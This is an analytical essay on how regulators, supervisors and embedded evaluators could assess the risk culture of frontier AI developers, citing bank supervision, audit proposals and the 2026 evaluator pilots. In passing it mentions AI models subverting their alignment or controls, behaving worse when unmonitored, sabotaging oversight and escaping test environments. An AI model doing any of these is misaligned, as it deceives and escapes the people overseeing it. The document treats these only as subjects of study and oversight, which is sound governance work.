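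Another objection is that companies would prepare for the assessment. Boeing's lawyers briefed some interviewees even though the panel could only make recommendations. With a licence at stake, managers might rehearse answers, choose a good week for the survey or move a critic to another project before the visit. They could also tailor written records to the assessment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the appearance of safety without changing what it does. It cites research on employers that produced the minimum documentation to satisfy rules on sexual harassment.

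Assessors can partly guard against coaching by choosing the interviewees themselves, speaking to former staff and contractors, and comparing what people say with emails and draft reports written before anyone expected a visit. An employer that coaches 200 people also risks one of them telling the assessors.

These defences are weaker against staff who would give favourable answers without being coached. Employees of a frontier developer may own shares in it, and nearly all of them depend on its ability to train models. A researcher who thinks her managers ignore warnings might not say so in a survey that could close down her project, because she would prefer to fix the problem from inside. Anonymity protects her from her managers but not from losing the project. A high pass mark with severe consequences for failure could therefore make the answers less truthful even if the company did nothing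 to influence them.

The most basic objection, from Kroll and colleagues, is to treating culture as a component that a company can install with predictable effects on risk. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they compare this mistake to treating culture as an operating system. In their account, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate. For example, it may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already accepted that it will sometimes take a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

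Under a scoring scheme, companies have an incentive to add the components that earn points. A licence might, for example, give points for appointing an official critic to challenge each launch. Kroll and colleagues report experiments in which a designated devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a procedural exercise. A critic without independence, information or influence might earn the developer points without having any effect.

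Silicon Valley Bank shows how a safety process can exist and still fail. When a stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, its risk department changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run that led to its collapse. An assessor using a checklist could have missed the problem, because the bank had tested its own risks and acted on the result.

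Outsiders can accept this warning and still assess culture. Kroll and colleagues accept that some kinds of team training substantially improve safety, and they argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation have to bind the company. They object to expecting a fixed reduction in risk from each practice. This objection is a serious problem for *Affirmative safety* if a regulator treats a culture score as proof that risk is below 1 in 100,000, but less serious if the regulator uses the score only to judge how far to trust the rest of the developer's evidence.

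Their own example of a practice that works suggests what an assessor might look for. Large technology companies employ engineers to keep online services running within an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. When a service exceeds it, new features have to wait. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review. An AI developer could similarly agree in advance which test results would delay a launch. An assessor could then count how often such results occurred and how often executives launched anyway, and read the reasons they recorded. This would show whether the company followed its own rule when doing so meant a loss, though it would not measure the whole culture.

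### A pass mark or a guide to inspection

A regulator could use the same findings to decide how closely to inspect a developer, without setting a pass mark. If staff distrusted the reporting channel, inspectors could read its case log and interview the people who had used it. If the executive waiting to launch a model controlled the pay of the people testing it, the regulator could repeat the tests or have outsiders do so. A developer with better findings would have fewer inspections and could rely more on its own evidence.

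The main advantage is that mistakes do less harm. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments are of developers with a dangerous culture and the other 80 are of developers with a sound one. The method is fairly good and classifies 80% of each group correctly.

| | Result | With a pass mark | With findings that guide inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous culture, poor score | 16 | Refused permission | Closer inspection |
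| Dangerous culture, good score | 4 | Permission granted | Ordinary inspection |
| Sound culture, poor score | 16 | Wrongly refused permission | Unnecessary inspection |
| Sound culture, good score | 64 | Permission granted | Ordinary inspection |

Half of the 32 poor scores go to developers with a sound culture. If these developers lose permission, the public loses whatever their models would have offered, and some of the work may move to less careful competitors. If they only receive extra visits, they lose some staff time. Both approaches initially miss the four dangerous developers with good scores, but passing a permission test may also reassure customers and officials that these developers are safe. Staff also have less reason to protect the company in their answers if a poor score only leads to extra visits, so the method might become more accurate.

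Extra inspections do not stop a developer that is willing to put up with them, and a regulator with ten inspectors may not be able to carry them out. The threat of refusing permission gives executives a stronger reason to pay attention to culture before anyone visits. A regulator could also refuse permission to a developer whose model passes every test but whose managers have shown that they will conceal the next failure.

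A sensible rule could therefore let a regulator refuse a developer permission because of its culture only for conduct the regulator can prove, such as falsifying a safety test, hiding a serious incident or dismissing someone for reporting one. These acts are evidence of a dangerous culture, and a developer can contest each of them on the facts. General findings about attitudes would determine only how closely the regulator checks the developer. This is closer than a minimum score to what OSART missions do. It is also compatible with *Affirmative safety*, since the developer would still have to prove that its risks were low. A regulator with doubts about the culture would accept less of that proof on the developer's word.

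## Continuous public supervision of frontier developers

To check a developer more closely when it doubts the company's risk culture, a regulator needs officials who follow the company between formal reviews. Bank regulators call this supervision, and some researchers want governments to supervise frontier AI developers similarly. Their proposals contain little about culture, but the powers they describe are better suited to assessing culture than a yearly audit is.

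### Information and discretion

Wills makes the main case for supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. He describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Officials can gather non-public information by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at any level, without first opening an investigation. They can also use their judgement about how to act on it. They might give informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

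The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would not have to meet a minimum standard for risk culture before training a model.

Wills prefers judgement to detailed rules because frontier AI changes too fast for rules to keep up and many of the gravest risks are uncertain. Supervisors can build expertise, spread good safety practices between developers, and hold back stricter measures until they find evidence of serious danger. They can also learn about models that companies use only internally, which a rule tied to public release would miss.

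Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using supervision: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets them. For culture, the last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody has shown that officials can judge a developer's culture reliably.

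Wills does not mention culture in his post, but it is a small step to infer that officials who watch meetings and interview junior staff would learn how a company treats bad news. The EU's AI Office, which apparently cannot require interviews, has no comparable way to find out.

### Teams that stay with one company

A more intensive proposal, called "dedicated continuous supervision", builds on Wills's case. Supervision is continuous when officials keep receiving information through frequent reports, regular meetings and unannounced questions, and occasionally examine one subject in more depth. It is dedicated when the same officials follow one company for years. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

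The officials do not have to work in the company's offices. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants, but British bank supervisors mostly work elsewhere. Few industries have such teams, partly because they are expensive. With perhaps three to six American companies at the frontier, the same staffing would require 45 to 120 people, and fees from the companies could pay for them.

This proposal lists a company's internal culture among the things a dedicated team would come to understand, along with its technology, approach to risk and key people. But culture is only background knowledge for the team, and the proposal sets no standard of culture that a company could fail.

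### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover a company based on its own characteristics rather than the computing power used for a particular model. Its illustrative test is annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would cover a laboratory with rich investors but few sales, which Illinois's revenue test exempts.

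One of their reasons is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a California bill from the same year.

Another reason is that some dangers do not come from a model. A company might guard its algorithms badly, fail to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal governance mechanism meant to prevent such failures. The last example comes closest to risk culture, because it concerns how managers treat a check on their own decisions.

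Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. The same reasoning applies to culture, although they do not say so. If a company came under supervision only after a bad staff survey, it would avoid running surveys. A spending test does not create this incentive because it applies regardless of survey results.

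The paper does not endorse any particular duties for the companies. It lists possibilities ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. The intermediate options are a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, and governance mechanisms to ensure that a company applies its own risk rules. The paper does not discuss whether staff would feel free to use these structures. It supports supervising the whole company but does not propose a supervisor like Wills's.

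### From a meeting to an order

Wills does not describe how an official would judge culture, and neither do Ball and Ramakrishnan. Bank supervision suggests a procedure.

A new supervisor would start by learning how the company makes decisions, including who can delay a release and who sets the safety team's pay. She would read the safety framework and the files from several past launches, and interview people she had chosen herself from different levels of the company.

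She would then meet many of the same people every few weeks and, as bank supervisors do, ask managers how they became comfortable with a particular decision. After each meeting she could request documents to check their answers, such as earlier drafts of a risk assessment. One evasive answer means little, but if managers described three decisions as unanimous and the emails contained objections each time, she would have evidence of a pattern.

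Before an examiner reached a finding about one company, her agency could examine the same question at every developer. Bank regulators call this a horizontal examination. It would show whether the company's handling of objections was unusual, and it would bring in colleagues who do not know the company's managers.

The first formal step could be a private finding. American bank supervisors send a written notice called a "Matter Requiring Attention", which Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* describes as a request to correct a problem, with no immediate consequences in itself. A notice to an AI developer might state that, in four of its last five releases, managers changed the safety team's conclusions without telling the team. Keeping the notice private makes it easier for managers to admit the problem, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the supervisor acted.

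The company would then propose a remedy and a date. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, thinks supervisors should not dictate a procedure where a firm's own would work as well. The supervisor should therefore require a result, for instance that safety staff see any change to their conclusions and can respond to it before release. She would follow the next few launches to find out whether the remedy worked, because she could not learn that from a new policy document.

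A bank that ignores a supervisor's notice may get a worse rating or face formal action. Management is one of six components that supervisors rate from 1 to 5, and a poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and require it to seek approval to change directors or senior managers. Regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its officials.

Supervisors did not always have these intermediate steps. In the nineteenth century, the federal regulator sometimes let violations pass because its main sanction, closing the bank, was so drastic. An AI supervisor whose only strong power was to revoke a licence would have the same difficulty. The law would also have to settle whether the supervisor could order changes because of how managers treat dissent. Wills describes supervisors as imposing consequences for breaches of legal requirements, so without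 a legal duty that covers how managers treat dissent, an AI supervisor might only be able to persuade.

### A concern overruled before a release

In this invented case, a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. An annual inspector visits in November.

| Date | Event | What a continuing supervisor can see | What an annual inspector can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Two safety researchers ask for three more weeks of tests, because the model breaks into simulated networks more often than the draft risk assessment admits | The request, and the researchers' explanation at a regular meeting | The request, if someone kept it and she knows to ask |
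| 27 May | The head of research, who allowed four days, overrules them at the launch meeting, and the assessment's rating changes from "unresolved" to "low" | The argument and both drafts, while a delay is still possible | A final rating of "low" and a note about four days of extra tests |
| July | One of the researchers moves to another team | The move, and separate accounts of it from her and her manager | A changed staff list |
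| September | The safety team requests no extra time before the next release | A silence to compare with May | A launch file with no objections |

The overruling does not by itself show a bad culture. Somebody has to decide, and the researchers may have been wrong about the risk. The supervisor would want to know whether the head of research answered the researchers' argument, who changed the rating, and whether the researchers knew about the change. The move in July may have been a promotion. The team may have asked for nothing in September because it had enough time from the start. A supervisor who already knows these people can ask them about each event soon after it happens, before memories fade or everyone settles on the same account.

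A determined annual inspector with access to every email could reconstruct much of this, but only if she suspected that the May drafts mattered. She could not delay a release that had happened five months earlier. She would also struggle to learn what people said aloud, such as a remark that ended the argument in the launch meeting.

A supervisor with continuous access can still miss things. Once she attends launch meetings, managers may settle disagreements in private beforehand. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on personal messaging accounts so that supervisors can read the record, but people can still talk in person. The supervisor also depends on the company to sort and summarise far more documents than she could read. And if she has watched ten releases go smoothly after the safety team's objections were overruled, she may come to see overruling the team as normal, much as NASA's engineers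 came to accept the O-ring erosion.

### Whether supervisors would stay independent

Supervisors who adopt the company's view of what is normal show a form of regulatory capture, in which officials serve the interests of the firms they oversee. Wills accepts that this is a danger, particularly because AI companies can pay much more than governments. Discretion increases the danger, since a sympathetic official can be more lenient when not bound by a fixed rule.

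Agencies can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and have another agency review their work. However, rotation removes some of the knowledge of people and past decisions needed to judge a company's culture, and a long ban on industry jobs could deter the few available experts.

Tarullo doubts that the hope of a job in banking explains most lenient supervision. Banks have good reason to hire rigorous people, and a study he cites attributes supervisors' moves into banking to the banks' need for expertise. He thinks careers inside the agency matter more. Supervisors avoid raising concerns that their superiors might dismiss, partly because a bank that learns of the dismissal may start to ignore them. An agency that judges whether a developer's staff speak up could therefore have staff who are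 reluctant to speak up themselves.

### What went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank

Tarullo's main example of failed supervision is Silicon Valley Bank, the bank that altered its risk model after an unwelcome result. It had quadrupled in size in a few years, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and it had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it collapsed in March 2023. Its supervisors focused almost exclusively on its process for managing the risk that depositors would withdraw their money, and neglected how exposed it was to that risk. They also did not take quick and tough action over the altered model.

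Supervisors of AI developers could repeat this mistake. An official might spend a year studying how a developer runs its launch meetings and miss that the developer's model can escape from a test environment. Her findings about culture should help her choose which tests to repeat, but she would still need the test results.

Supervision that ignores governance is also risky. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the minimum before it failed in 2023.

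Tarullo traces part of the problem to checklists. Agency leaders cannot watch what each supervisor does, so they set priorities, which accumulate into a list over time. Supervisors who work through the list are fairly safe from criticism, but pursuing a concern that isn't on it leaves them less time for the list and risks a reprimand. As a result, supervisors can make needless demands over small matters and also miss dangers.

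Culture fits badly into this system. Supervisors would probably measure it by counting training sessions and survey replies if it were on the list. Without it on the list, they would have little reason to spend a month finding out why a safety team had stopped raising concerns.

Expertise is scarce even in banking. Tarullo thinks the average supervisor at a large bank is very unlikely to be able to detect the hidden risks that the rules fail to contain. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power would attract good people to an AI agency despite lower pay. That may work for a team of 20, but the team would need the same rare mix of skills as licensing assessors.

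### Discretion that outsiders cannot see

A bank whose supervisor demands too much can complain to her superiors or to a member of Congress, but outsiders rarely know when a supervisor demands too little, and the harm may appear only years later. Tarullo adds that agency leaders who want weaker regulation can tell supervisors to demand less, without going through the public procedure for changing a rule.

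In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the legal protection against dismissal for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Tarullo expects the reasoning to extend to other independent agencies, including two of the three federal bank regulators. An American AI supervisor would then probably answer to the president. An administration might tell it to ignore risk culture, or might use risk culture as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. Wills also lists arbitrary or biased decisions among the drawbacks of supervision.

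It would help if the agency gave written reasons for every finding, let companies appeal to officials outside the team, and set deadlines for deciding whether to escalate a concern. Tarullo thinks a clear escalation process would be useful at the margin. Publishing the findings is harder. He warns that supervisors might respond by putting less in writing, and there are so few frontier developers that readers could easily guess which company an anonymous finding described.

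Research on large samples of banks suggests on the whole that supervision has made them safer, and Tarullo does not conclude that they would be safer without it. The public hears about supervisors' failures much more often than their successes. Without supervisors, the rules would have to be much stricter to contain the same risk. That argument is at least as strong for AI developers, because regulators do not yet know what many of the stricter rules should be.

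He thinks the most promising change is an AI system that flags possible problems at banks, combined with a record of how supervisors respond to each one. This might reduce the reluctance to raise unlisted concerns. An agency that supervised AI developers might have to buy such a system from one of them.

Supervision could also begin before a law requires it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts in which investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. It concedes that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. Even with a law, a supervisor's authority would largely end at the border. An official in London could interview a developer's British staff but might have no right to attend the meeting in San Francisco where managers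 overrule them.

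## Private audits and embedded evaluators

Private organisations already do some of what Wills wants officials to do. They visit frontier developers, read internal documents and sometimes interview staff, but only as far as each developer allows. In January 2026 researchers published a plan to turn such visits into proper audits. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access who work inside a company.

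### What an auditor would verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would be private companies or nonprofits with deep and secure access to non-public information. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, research groups that already assess frontier developers. These authors have experience with such assessments and may also benefit if more are done.

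An auditor can verify only what a developer has claimed, and has nothing to verify if the developer makes no claims about its culture. Evaluating the culture requires a standard rather than a claim. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing depends on meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. An auditor could borrow the seven indicators in the EU Code, but would have to decide alone how much evidence is enough.

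The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company from a test of one component, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. They therefore include the company's internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

Two of their reasons for bringing in outsiders concern culture, although they do not describe them as cultural. Members of close teams tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, which psychologists call groupthink. Safety teams also come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early so it can launch on time.

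Brundage and colleagues class governance and safety culture as slower-moving, and their plan would have both assessed in depth at intervals. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as how a model responds to outside users. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review.

### Four levels of assurance

The plan ranks audits by how much their readers have to take on trust. At the lowest AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The last column of the table shows what each level would mean for culture.

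| Level | What the auditor can assess | When the authors think it is achievable | What this means for culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Now: it is the peak of current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI generally | Little beyond chance observations |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Soon, for the developers closest to the state of the art | Probably the lowest level at which an auditor could reach a judgement |
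| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | A judgement that depends less on the company's account of itself |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough confidence to exclude significant deception | Not yet feasible | Assurance that managers had not staged the evidence |

Higher levels take longer and cost more. Access would grow with the level and scope of the audit, and could include a model's internal workings, the training process, governance records, staff interviews and how the company divides its computing power between teams. Information on computing power would help to check Measure 8.2 of the EU Code, on resources. Governance records and interviews would matter most for assessing culture, because an auditor could use them to compare the official account of a decision with what the people involved remember.

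An AAL-2 audit could reveal that a safety team distrusts its managers, but if the team reported trust, the audit could not rule out that managers had coached it to do so. Brundage and colleagues want funders to invest in research that would make the upper assurance levels feasible. Better tools might one day let auditors prove how much computing power a training run used. A tool that lets them prove 30 interviewees spoke freely is much harder to imagine, so AAL-4 may never be achievable for culture, even if it becomes routine for hardware.

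The plan also lets auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. This is important when assessing culture, because a remark about one launch may lead the auditor to a different team or a former employee. A contract that fixes the interviewees in advance would prevent the auditor from following such leads.

### The pledges of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. His proposals included placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman said the evaluators would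 have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Anthropic described similar access. Its evaluators could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For an assessment of culture, the comparison with an employee is the important part of both promises. An employee reads the company's message channels, hears why a colleague left a project and can ask about it, none of which is possible for a visitor who sees only models and test results.

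OpenAI then published its preferred terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they comprised four areas for assessment and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that staff fear retaliation, because early notice gives managers time to work out who complained.

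### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

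The agreement covers Anthropic as an organisation as well as its models. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company has no veto. A finding that managers had ignored a warning would seem to fall under "practices". Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories that it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The legal exclusion could still hide some of the best evidence, since companies often bring in lawyers once a dispute with an employee becomes serious.

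Access to internal tools on a par with the risk teams' probably includes many staff messages, though Anthropic's promise does not mention them. It also does not mention launch meetings or board papers. METR's best way to learn about management decisions may therefore be to talk to the people who took part in them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, the day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff. METR's permission to talk with staff as colleagues do comes close to that, but a colleague cannot promise that a manager won't ask about the conversation.

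Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, but they don't have the same access as an employee.

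METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, published on 5 November, covered automated research. Both concern dangers from AI systems. METR had reviewed earlier risk reports without employee-level access, so these reviews are not in themselves evidence of what the new arrangement makes possible.

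### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and third parties.

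He is a party to the dispute, and outsiders cannot tell how many colleagues he means. But if he is right, within days staff became less willing to talk to assessors, a change that infrequent culture reviews could miss.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, all research groups that study AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

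Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That record could be a small piece of evidence about culture, since it would show how managers respond to inconvenient requests.

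| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Subversion by models, and whether it is detectable | Scope and quality of alignment tests |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Internal messages | Probably some, through internal tools | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system | No access to Slack |
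| Management decisions | Arguably part of "practices" | Not among the agreed questions | Not in the pilot, but partly planned for 2027 |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories, no veto | Redactions, and a special rule on what staff say | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's planned follow-up would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This is the closest any of OpenAI's agreements comes to examining how managers make decisions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

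OpenAI has replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. These are fair points about a first attempt that no law required, but they do not explain the gap between the pilots and Altman's promise. He made that promise two months earlier, when there were no standards either.

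### Why the interview rules matter most for culture

Apollo Research may talk to employees whom OpenAI has selected, and may suggest others. If someone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who worries about retaliation is unlikely to talk to the team on those terms.

Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule gives some protection against gossip and honest mistakes, and it may do little harm when the claim is about a model. If an engineer said that a model behaves worse when it detects no sign of monitoring, for example, Apollo could test this and publish the result.

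Suppose instead that the engineer says her manager told her to stop raising the problem because it would delay a release. There may be no document recording this, and an experiment can't reproduce the conversation. OpenAI would have to confirm a damaging account of its manager, and if it refused, readers would learn only that Apollo had heard something it could not publish. These terms are therefore most likely to keep private the evidence that matters most for assessing culture.

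Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that assessors lacked access to Slack, where they could see what staff tell one another, though the messages may also contain personal matters.

California sued OpenAI in the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI can contest this allegation in court. The four pilots will do little to test it, because they were designed to assess models and safeguards.

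### Earlier reviews of organisations and agents

Outsiders had reviewed frontier developers in several ways before the pledges. Some reviews covered the organisation and others covered its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a third-party **compliance review** about once a year. The review would focus on whether the company had kept the policy's main procedural commitments, not on substantive outcomes, so a company whose staff completed all the paperwork but never raised concerns would pass.

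**Certification under ISO/IEC 42001** also concerns the organisation. The international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. It covers leaders' commitment, staff awareness and internal audits, and its controls include a process for reporting concerns. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. An accredited certifier may well interview people to check that the system operates, but the public normally sees the certificate and not the interviews. The standard is also written for organisations of any size that build or use AI, and conformity with it does not show that a frontier developer listens to unwelcome findings about a severe risk.

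**METR's reviews of risk reports** assess a developer's argument about its models, using some internal evidence. For METR's pilot review, published in October 2025, Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers, interviews with key employees and an unredacted draft of a critical review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR used this material to judge the risk that models might sabotage Anthropic's work or oversight. An assessor of culture would also want the draft review, to compare what internal critics wrote with what the company finally published.

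In early 2026 METR widened its work to four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Google and Meta took part, which suggests developers will accept a shared external assessment if its subject is narrow enough. The report's subject was the agents, although what agents can do inside a company depends heavily on how closely people watch them.

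**METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident** was mainly about agents too. METR lists it on its *Featured Research* page as a "brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tried to establish what OpenAI's agents had done in July and why. They had six days on site in all, after an initial visit of two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

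The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators can catch an agent's misreading of a transcript by checking the transcript, but errors would be harder to catch if agents searched thousands of staff messages for signs of fear, because people who are afraid often write nothing.

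A review of the organisation would also have asked whether any staff had doubted that the test environment was secure. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents does include interviewing employees, as well as examining transcripts and the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR is now investigating the incidents at Anthropic, where its staff have much better access than the Hugging Face team had.

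### Public or private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and co-authors, compares nine auditing regimes from other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical model tests that need deep access, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. A private market under public oversight could handle tests that need only a model's outputs, along with governance and security audits, which other industries already have. The paper estimates that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff.

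Under this division, private auditors would probably assess culture as part of governance. Private assessors have already shown that they can move quickly, as METR had desks at Anthropic five weeks after Amodei's essay. The disadvantage of private assessors is that they depend on the company in several ways.

**Independence.** Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. A developer cannot choose its regulator this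 way, though officials may lose their independence too.

Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce, both nonprofits, take no payment for their assessments and so depend on other funders, although developers supply computing power or free use of their models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Taxes or compulsory fees would let a public body avoid asking the company for money, though it would have to argue with a legislature about its budget.

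**Confidentiality** favors public bodies when the secret is a model's architecture, since officials can work under secrecy laws and a nonprofit has only a contract. In an assessment of culture, employees need confidentiality most. METR can promise not to name an employee who talks to it, but it cannot protect her from dismissal or order the company to reinstate her. A public authority could do more if the law forbade retaliation against staff who talk to it. But an employee may find it easier to mention a small worry to an embedded evaluator than to make a statement to an official, particularly if the company's lawyers are present when the official visits.

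An evaluator's **right to publish** depends more on its contract than on whether it is a public or private body. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can stop SecureBio from publishing. Days before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that both developers wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The EU's AI Office also has to protect business secrets, and bank supervisors keep many findings private by design. An evaluator with METR's terms may therefore be able to publish more than a regulator could.

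Transluce cannot publish all of its findings, but it sends them unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. A report about dissent could therefore reach directors even if the published version gave only an outline. This would help only if the committee is willing to act against managers, and outsiders cannot check whether it is.

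Governments could also take the choice of auditor away from the company without employing every assessor themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Illinois, which will require yearly audits from 2028, has no such body. An auditor of auditors could set minimum terms for governance audits, including private interviews, free choice of interviewees and a right to report refusals. Developers would then have to accept those terms from every accredited auditor, and could no longer let one evaluator talk to staff as freely as a colleague could while limiting another to a list of approved interviewees.
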